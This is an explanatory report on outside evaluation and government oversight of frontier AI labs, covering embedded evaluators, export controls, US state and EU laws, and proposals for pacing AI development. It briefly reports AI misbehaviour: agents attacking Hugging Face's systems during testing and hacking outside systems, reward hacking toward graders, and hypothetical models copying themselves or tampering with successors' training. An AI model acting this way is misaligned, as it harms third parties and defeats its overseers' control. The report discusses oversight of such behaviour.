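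### Why testing a finished model is too late

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model only shortly before its release. Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and evaluators usually got the final one. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026), by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, gives three reasons why this access is not enough.

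A company may use a model for its own research long before releasing it. During that time, a misaligned model could run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Much also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model is running and what staff do when something looks wrong. An evaluator cannot learn this by questioning the model, which may also recognise that it is being tested.

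The attack on Hugging Face supports the argument. OpenAI's agents carried it out during internal testing, so a check on the finished model would have come after the damage. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites further evidence from its joint work with OpenAI, in which models increasingly favoured the grader's preferences over the user's request as reinforcement learning went on. A single test at the end might reveal that tendency, but not when it began or which part of the training caused it.

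Apollo Research has an interest in this argument, because it wants to be an embedded evaluator and offers its own monitoring software. The argument is still sound, though it applies less to misuse. Criminals use the model that a company sells, so the finished version is the right one to test for misuse, and testing it exposes fewer of the company's secrets.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early attempts by outsiders to evaluate AI companies from the inside. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not question the model involved or get direct access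 to the relevant infrastructure data. There were so many records that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Evidently, evaluators can work in a company's offices and still lack the access they need.

### Anthropic's promise

In September Amodei promised to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both how it trained its models and the finished products. He cited banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

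Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's access had begun. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can make them redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto the publication of their conclusions. The company was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. By the end of November, Amodei was proposing that the law require embedded evaluators.

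This was quick progress on the promise, at least for METR. Anthropic's other large partner is the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Under Anthropic's own rules, evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may well meet these rules, but it earns part of its revenue by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, and a damning report on a leading model would be bad for that business.

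Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre it shares with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The essay also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

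METR has publicly told Anthropic that the company's evidence was inadequate, which partly answers the first complaint. But friendship can have subtler effects that are harder to rule out, such as making an evaluator slow to suspect the worst. Six people are also few for a company that has recruited thousands. Gyges is right about authority, since Anthropic volunteered the access and can withdraw it.

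### OpenAI's pilots

Altman made the same pledge as Amodei on 12 September. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), one principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Computer security researchers sensibly follow the same custom because criminals also read their reports. The case for delay is weaker when an assessor finds that a model deceives its operators, because criminals would have more trouble exploiting that.

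On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

- Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months. They will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or control. They will ask whether training rewards it, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether anyone would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.
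- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks judging how well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which is getting a high score without really doing the task.
- METR will search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far. It has also provisionally agreed to test the company's monitoring.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI to monitor and debug training runs.

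Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The post also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which is fairly good evidence of its independence.

The terms for Apollo Research and Transluce are set out below beside METR's at Anthropic.

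| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools and unpublished data | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, including their raw reasoning, with selected tests and transcripts |
| Duration | Eleven weeks for the autumn study, then ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
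| Payment | None, apart from free use of models | OpenAI supplies tools and compute | None, though OpenAI covers compute, devices and workspace |
| Redaction | Anthropic may remove non-public information | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask to remove non-public information, and Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |
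| Staff interviews | About fifteen in the autumn study | With approved staff. Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own proof, to publish what they tell it | Not among the announced terms |
| Disputes | METR may say that redactions affected its findings | Apollo may say that OpenAI withheld confirmation, and how this limits its conclusions | Transluce may appeal to executives and then to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee |

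These terms are better than the ones OpenAI used a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of its old contracts, which required evaluators to get written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI also treated the output of unreleased models as confidential. It offered to pay all its assessors, whatever they found, although some declined.

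The ban on publishing results about internal-only models preserves much of the old secrecy. If the most worrying risks arise before release, as Apollo Research argues, these are the models outsiders most need to know about. Transluce will give its complete findings to the foundation's safety committee, which can order OpenAI to hold back a model. The committee could therefore act on the findings without the public learning what they were.

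Several researchers complained that this was not what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots".

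OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to people who were not on the approved list and could request official statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said OpenAI was giving access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

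The critics are right that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access, and it has no reason to play down its own role. But a narrow assessment can still be a good one. METR will set its own priorities within the training run it examines, and a serious problem there would be worth knowing about even if METR saw nothing else. Mowshowitz largely agrees. He welcomes the pilots as something nobody forced OpenAI to do, but insists that they don't fulfill the pledge.

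We should know fairly soon whether the pilots are a first step. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow theirs with a broader assessment in early 2027, and Transluce will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. Altman broke his promise if the second round resembles the first, but was just slow to keep it if the second round is broader and the refusals are few.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

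In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, amid allegations that confidential information had gone to METR. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond what their jobs required. They wrote that the investigation had no precedent, so OpenAI was working out its policies as it went along, and that Korbak had made every effort to follow them. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He said that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

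Wang's case involved an executive's email account, which she had permission to use for recruiting. She had asked the company to end her access when she no longer needed it, but it had not. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking a story about OpenAI's research to The Information, a technology news site.

OpenAI also has a reasonable case. A company will not open its records to an evaluator unless it can control what information gets out. If each researcher decides privately what METR may see, the agreed rules on access and redaction mean very little. The letter is also one side's account of a dispute, and its claim that the rules were unclear could be true even if somebody broke one. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because OpenAI holds most of the evidence.

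Whoever was right, the dismissals probably made evaluation harder. Korbak and others wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to state clearly how its staff could work with outside safety groups. The rules for the November pilots make this clearer, partly by restricting contact. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo Research, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who wanted to warn the assessors discreetly that a test had been rigged would need another channel.

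That is a serious loss, because tips from staff are among the best sources an investigator can have. An evaluator with six weeks to review millions of transcripts needs to know where to look. The evaluator can also help the whistleblower by checking the claim against the records. Whistleblowers are sometimes mistaken or hold a grudge, so this check protects the company as well as the public.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives AI whistleblowers some protection. It forbids large developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to state or federal authorities, or to a responsible person inside the company. It also requires an anonymous internal channel for reports. But the law does not list private evaluators such as METR among the protected recipients. OpenAI used to have exit agreements under which departing employees could lose shares they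 had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped these agreements in May 2024, after journalists found out about them.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually good evidence on what makes an auditor honest. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required its most polluting factories to have an outside audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured the factory's emissions and reported them to the state regulator.

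The economists worked with the regulator on 473 factories and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules. The experimenters assigned each of these factories an auditor at random instead of letting it pick its own, and a central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

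Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their chimney smoke, when the true figure was 59 per cent. A suspicious number of readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

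The factories then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear because the regulator could fine them or close them down. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each contributed.

AI evaluation has few of these features. Nobody assigns evaluators at random. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own, and OpenAI also approves each person Transluce sends, citing security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Random assignment would be awkward while so few groups have the skill, but a public body could vet half a dozen of them and allocate the work.

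METR took no money for its study of Anthropic, and Transluce will take none from OpenAI, so payment is less of a problem than it was in Gujarat. But an evaluator that wants to continue its work still needs the company to renew its access. This gives the company some of the same influence that a factory has when it can withhold an auditor's fee.

No common fund pays for outside evaluation either, although the companies could easily afford one. The $1 billion that Anthropic expects to spend over five years is $200 million a year, enough to employ 400 evaluators at $500,000 each. A regulator could collect that amount as a levy and distribute it itself.

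There are no systematic re-checks. The closest example is Mythos 5, whose misbehaviour AISI and Anthropic analysed separately. In Gujarat, a second technician could return to the same chimney with the same instrument, but there is no agreed instrument for measuring alignment, so two honest teams could reach different answers. A second team could still check whether the company had supplied complete records and whether a reported score could be reproduced. EconoTimes reports a similar point from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, who said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

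New rules may repeat Gujarat's original mistake. Illinois's SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues cite, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and six companies have promised the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of December. If each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, auditors who want to keep their contracts will have the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's did.

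### Acting on what evaluators find

Amodei's example of bank supervisors is a good one, but they failed embarrassingly at Wells Fargo. The American bank had federal examiners working permanently on its premises, with legal powers that METR lacks. In January 2010 they learned of about 700 complaints from whistleblowers that staff were gaming the bank's sales targets. They asked the executive responsible, who attributed the number of complaints to a culture that encouraged people to complain. The regulator's review in 2017 found no record that the examiners had then looked for the cause. By then the bank had admitted that its employees might have opened about two million accounts without the customers' permission.

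The examiners had access, legal authority and an insider's tip, but for years they did not use them. An obligation to follow up in writing might have helped. Charnock and colleagues propose something similar for AI, with continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every three months. Each company would make one senior employee formally accountable for responding and would publish a list of the recommendations it planned to adopt. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or to a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

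They would bring in the government only for problems that were particularly serious or that other measures had failed to fix. American meat inspection is much stricter. A slaughterhouse cannot legally sell its meat across state lines without federal inspection, and an inspector who finds a serious hazard can stop the line that day.

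## Can national governments take charge?

American meat inspectors can stop a production line under a strict inspection law that Congress passed in 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted readers. No American law gives officials such clear power over an AI model. But governments have several means of control that companies and private evaluators lack, and in 2026 the United States tried some of them.

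A government's mildest tool is compulsory disclosure, which makes a company hand over information and punishes it for refusing or lying. A licence goes further by making the company wait for approval, so it can't go ahead while officials are unsure, as it could under an ordinary rule until somebody stopped it. This is attractive for AI because even good evaluators are often unsure, but it also delays models that turn out to be safe. Export controls are licences for sending goods or knowledge to foreigners. Liability makes a company pay for harm after it has caused it. Courts award that money, and they can also restrain officials who go beyond their powers.

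### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom they would choose together with officials. The director of the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, would decide which models were covered, using a classified test of hacking ability. Under a separate clause, nothing in these provisions authorizes compulsory licensing.

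The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out several gaps in the order: a developer could decline to take part, the definition might cover too few models, and the review might be too short to find the dangers. The order also came with no new money. And because hacking ability decides which models count, a model that deceived its operators but hacked poorly might never be reviewed.

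### Ninety minutes on a Friday

Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company needed a licence before it let any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use them anywhere in the world. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an account by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

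Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter did not explain the security concern. Officials had only verbally described a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. This is the accused company's account, and officials may have had classified evidence. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the complaint about the model apparently came from Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic.

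An agency usually has to publish a draft and consider comments before regulating an industry. The Commerce Department avoided this by sending an "is informed" letter, which, as Lawfare explains, can immediately impose a licence requirement on one company. Commerce had often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China, according to Just Security. But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls their use on AI models and on access to those models unprecedented.

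An essay in the Harvard Law Review found the legal basis odd. One rule that Commerce cited concerns military intelligence users from a fixed set of countries, including Russia and China, yet the letter applied to every foreigner. The regulations also exempt some widely available software, which gave Anthropic a plausible defence. Anthropic would have found it hard to bring a case in time, because the export-control statute excludes most ordinary judicial review.

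Commerce lifted its controls without a court having to decide the matter. On 26 June it let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). It dropped the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, and customers began to get Fable 5 back the next day.

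### A licence in all but name

Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, argues that these events created a licensing system. He made the case in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and again in October in *The Many Open Questions*, on the legal site Lawfare (Conner, 2026). His best evidence is that on 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still under control, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release. OpenAI had agreed voluntarily, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that displeased the government.

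Conner is right about how the system works in practice. A company shows officials its model, waits, and releases it when they approve. But the arrangement lacks the protections that licensing normally gives applicants, who can read the conditions and appeal a refusal. The administration finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. In October Conner was still asking which models it covered and whether companies could share models with other governments, which Britain's AISI would need to know.

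The US government has more power over AI than its critics in the industry assumed, and more than any developer has over its rivals. It took two of the world's most capable models off the market in an evening, without a new law. Its power over training is less certain, because the letter dealt only with who could use two finished models and Anthropic remained free to train its next model.

It is harder to judge whether officials knew what they were doing. Before Fable 5's launch, the US government, AISI and several private groups had helped Anthropic spend thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. Some officials therefore knew them well, but the government published nothing connecting their findings to the letter.

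The public also could not rule out a grudge against Anthropic. The Defense Department had been trying since February to label the company a "supply chain risk" after a contract dispute. A federal judge in California blocked part of that effort in March, and an appeals court in Washington let another part stand in April. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model and refusing it to the Democrats. Nobody has accused officials of doing this, but without published rules, such favoritism would be hard to prove.

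Commentators with little else in common objected to the June episode or to the kind of power behind it. The libertarian Cato Institute thought the lack of known facts was itself a bad sign for the rule of law, and it wanted Congress to legislate. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued that any federal "choke point" would become a political tool for later administrations, whatever its designers intended. It preferred the voluntary testing that CAISI already did. Since June, however, companies can never be sure how voluntary a request from Washington is.

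According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework also leaves out open-weight models, even though nobody can recall them once they are released. New rules for these models might not survive in court. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that recent rulings leave the federal government only limited room to regulate them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, adds that nobody knows whether model weights count as speech, and recommends designing any licence as though they might.

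A partial precedent dates from the 1990s, when officials told the mathematician Daniel Bernstein that he needed an export licence to publish encryption code. In 1999 an appeal court ruled by two to one that the requirement violated his freedom of speech. The court later withdrew the ruling to hear the case again, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

### The White House Accord

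On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a single page with "four layers of controls and auditing", one of which outside evaluators would provide and another independent board members. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

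The signatories agreed on dates at a meeting with the president's AI task force in early December. Stan (2026) gives the timetable in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is a vice chair.

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
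- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The companies will hire their auditors a month before they need to have standards for the auditors to apply, and the timetable sets no deadline for finishing an audit. An internal team is useful only if executives listen to it. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

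The Accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline. But the FTC can sue companies for deceiving the public, and for years it has treated broken privacy promises as deception. It might treat a broken promise to hire an auditor the same way, if its leaders wanted to. The White House may also go further, since Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), and the Accord refers vaguely to future laws.

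### How Boeing certified its own aircraft

Unlike the June framework, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had clear authority from Congress, public rules, and the power to keep an aircraft on the ground. It still approved the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

Both crashes involved software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft climbing too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time, so a faulty reading could set it off repeatedly. Early in the design, MCAS could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees after test flights, but some of the FAA engineers who had assessed the system's safety never learned of the change. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its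 pilots had deceived the officials responsible for training requirements.

The FAA had delegated much of the inspection to Boeing. Around 1,500 Boeing employees did certification work on the agency's behalf, and a few dozen officials supervised them. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The people who understood the aircraft worked for Boeing, and those who did certification work answered to both Boeing and the FAA.

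An AI regulator would start from a weaker position than the FAA, which had decades of accident reports and knew which questions to ask about a flight control system, even if it did not always get honest answers. CAISI and its counterparts have far less information to work from, and under the Accord each company hires its own auditor. An official with the power to block a model might therefore depend on its developer for the reasons to block it.

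More knowledge did not always help the FAA either. After the first crash, its own analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX within a day and European regulators followed, while the FAA waited three days, until 13 March. The foreign regulators needed less certainty before acting, though they understood MCAS no better than the Americans did, and none of them had to ask the FAA's permission.

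### Rules in California, New York and Europe

California's SB 53 deals with officials' lack of knowledge by making large developers write their own safety rules and holding them to those rules. New York's RAISE Act, as amended after talks between the governor and legislators, is similar, while the EU's AI Act requires more.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
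| Whom it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers, on the same revenue test | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties usually starting at 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and report incidents within 72 hours | For the largest models: test them, assess and reduce serious risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents |
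| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, since January 2026 | Attorney general, from January 2027 | European Commission, with power to fine since August 2026 |

California's fines are small unless a company commits many violations, since a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than a day. A European fine could reach $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue. The European Commission can also demand that a provider restrict or withdraw a model.

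How a law defines an incident matters as much as the penalties it sets. California counts a loss of control as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. If nobody gets hurt, misbehaviour by a model generally counts only if the model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. An agent's break-in to another company's computers during a test might not count. Europe's code of practice, which helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act, covers cyberattacks involving a model more directly. Under the code, a company should make a first report within five days of learning of a serious breach.

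Signing the code is optional. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act's duties apply to all of them anyway, although models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Enforcement has hardly begun. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the group had misread the framework. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. The dispute was over an ambiguous sentence that OpenAI had written, which is a predictable weakness of letting companies draft the rules. But the Midas Project could make its accusation only because the law required OpenAI to publish its framework.

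### Five principles and four speed limits

In his November essay, Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the whole frontier. Existing laws contain versions of the first two. Illinois, for example, requires a yearly audit. The other three would go beyond any law in California, New York or the EU, and the last two would put the government in charge of how fast companies may improve their models.

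The AI Futures Project has suggested how that could work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe four options in *How to pace the US frontier*. They wrote up the options after brainstorming for most of a week, and they present the numbers as tentative.

- The government could order a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. One way to enforce it is to make companies spend all their computing power on serving customers.
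- It could require at least 70 per cent of compute to go to outside customers and 25 per cent to safety work. This would leave at most 5 per cent for everything else.
- It could let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- It could set a maximum level of risk, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month, and have outside assessors decide whether each company was below it.

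Inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the second option would require companies to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety compute. A company that disguised capability research as safety work would then be giving it to its rivals. The remaining 5 per cent is a tenth of the share that racing companies in Gan's model devote to capabilities, but about 80 times the share at Gan's coordinated pace.

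The third option, a nine-month wait, is much stricter than anything a company has volunteered. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into more capable ones. An auditor could check when a model finished training far more easily than whether it is aligned.

Lifland and colleagues consider the risk limit the best option if a government could run it well, but they admit that judging risk is subjective, which makes the system more vulnerable to malicious or incompetent officials. At the example figure of 1 per cent a month, the risk adds up to 11 per cent over a year and 45 per cent over five years. The limit would have to be far lower, and assessors who already disagree about whether a risk is 1 per cent or 90 per cent would have to measure it much more precisely.

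### The leaked bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill legislators were already considering. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic told reporters that this provision was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

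Anthropic had lost two models in an evening without a hearing, so it had good reason to want a judge involved. But its proposed test would require government lawyers to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, and they could rarely do so, since even METR spent eleven weeks inside the company without settling whether its models had crossed a warning threshold. The main ways of blocking a model divide the risk of error quite differently.

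| Arrangement | Who can block a model | What they must show | Protection for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter of June 2026 | Commerce Department | Nothing in public | Very limited court review |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | The court decides first |
| Conner's proposal | The executive branch, for a limited time | Not settled, but it must disclose its action | Court review and perhaps a veto by Congress |
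| EU AI Act | European Commission | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | Appeal to the EU's courts |

Conner's version looks the most promising, because it lets officials act on a reasonable suspicion and then makes them defend it. American judges already work this way with temporary restraining orders. A judge can grant one without hearing the other side, but unless the judge extends it, it normally lapses after 14 days, whereas the June controls lasted 18 days.

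### Should federal law override the states?

Preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. One argument for it is that a developer sells the same model in all 50 states, so a strict California rule in effect applies in Texas, whose residents can't vote for California's legislators. Another is that companies have to track definitions and deadlines that differ by state, which is hardest for small companies. Finally, only the federal government has the classified information needed to judge some threats.

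Opponents reply that Congress keeps proposing to remove the states' rules before it has written its own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that included no federal standards to replace them. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but he could not repeal them himself. If Congress had passed the moratorium, little would now constrain American developers beyond their voluntary promises and the possibility of another letter from the Commerce Department.

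Amodei has largely sided with the states since the draft leaked. He wrote, in passages Mowshowitz quotes with approval, that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz would allow only a very narrow federal override of state laws on frontier safety, but would accept a broader one on matters such as deepfakes and content labels.

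When two safety rules differ in strictness, a company can usually obey both by following the stricter one. For example, reporting a safety incident within 72 hours meets both New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline. A common reporting form would save everyone money, but a federal ceiling on state rules would also remove a second regulator that might act sooner, as other countries' regulators did when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the FAA.

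### Suing the developers

A government can also let injured people do some of the enforcement by suing. Under ordinary negligence law, a company that fails to take reasonable care has to pay for the harm that results. No official has to predict the danger, and a company that knows more than its regulator has a reason to use that knowledge. Amodei wants to keep this liability alongside new rules, and does not think obeying the rules should protect a company from lawsuits.

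Liability becomes a weaker deterrent as the possible harm grows. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion takes a 1 per cent risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company cannot pay more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $20 billion. Liability therefore gives it only a fifth of the incentive it should have to be careful. Liability cannot deter a company from risking human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

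On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking an order to block further development of the most advanced models before they cause harm. According to the Claims Journal, the non-profits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and on company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

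The leaders' warnings give the suit some strength, since the companies can hardly call the danger absurd. The legal obstacles are still large. Private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property, though California's Supreme Court made that easier for organisations to show in 2023, when it ruled that staff time spent responding to a harmful practice can count as such a loss. The judge would also have to decide which models are too advanced and when the ban should end, with even less expert help than a regulator has. An order covering five frontier developers would bring the judge close to being the single authority that nobody has agreed to create, though higher courts could overturn the order.

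### How fast a mistake gets corrected

Courts have so far been better at restraining officials than at slowing developers. They gave Anthropic at least a partial hearing against the Defense Department within weeks. But the June controls ended before any judge could rule on them, and a company with less money or fewer customers might not have survived a longer shutdown.

Legislatures can repair more, but they take longer. California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024, and a weaker one, SB 53, became law exactly a year later. After the second MAX crash, Congress changed the rules on aircraft certification, requiring manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems and giving the FAA more say over which company employees could act on the agency's behalf. The law passed in December 2020, 21 months after the crash, a delay longer than the whole dangerous period in Gan's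 model.

Slow lawmaking sometimes prevents mistakes. A law written in 2023 might well have regulated the wrong things, as Amodei argues, and California's second bill drew far less opposition than its first. States can also learn from one another faster than Congress can act, as New York did from California. But any bill Congress hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 has to start again. If Congress wants officials to be able to halt a dangerous model quickly, with a hearing soon afterwards, it has to pass the law giving them that power before they need it.

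## Can rival countries make and verify an agreement?

A law that let American officials halt a dangerous model would not bind anyone in China, and no international body could force either country to halt one. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or military action, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua, and the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply. In 2016 an arbitration tribunal rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea, and China ignored the ruling.

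Rival governments keep many agreements. Sometimes both simply want the result. Otherwise, each holds back because the other does, and threatens to stop holding back if it catches its rival cheating. Some treaties make this threat explicit. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, can leave with three months' notice. But the threat works only if each country prefers joint restraint to a joint race and can detect cheating before the cheater has a decisive lead. Much of the debate about AI treaties is therefore about verification, which means checking, without relying on a party's word, that it is doing what it promised.

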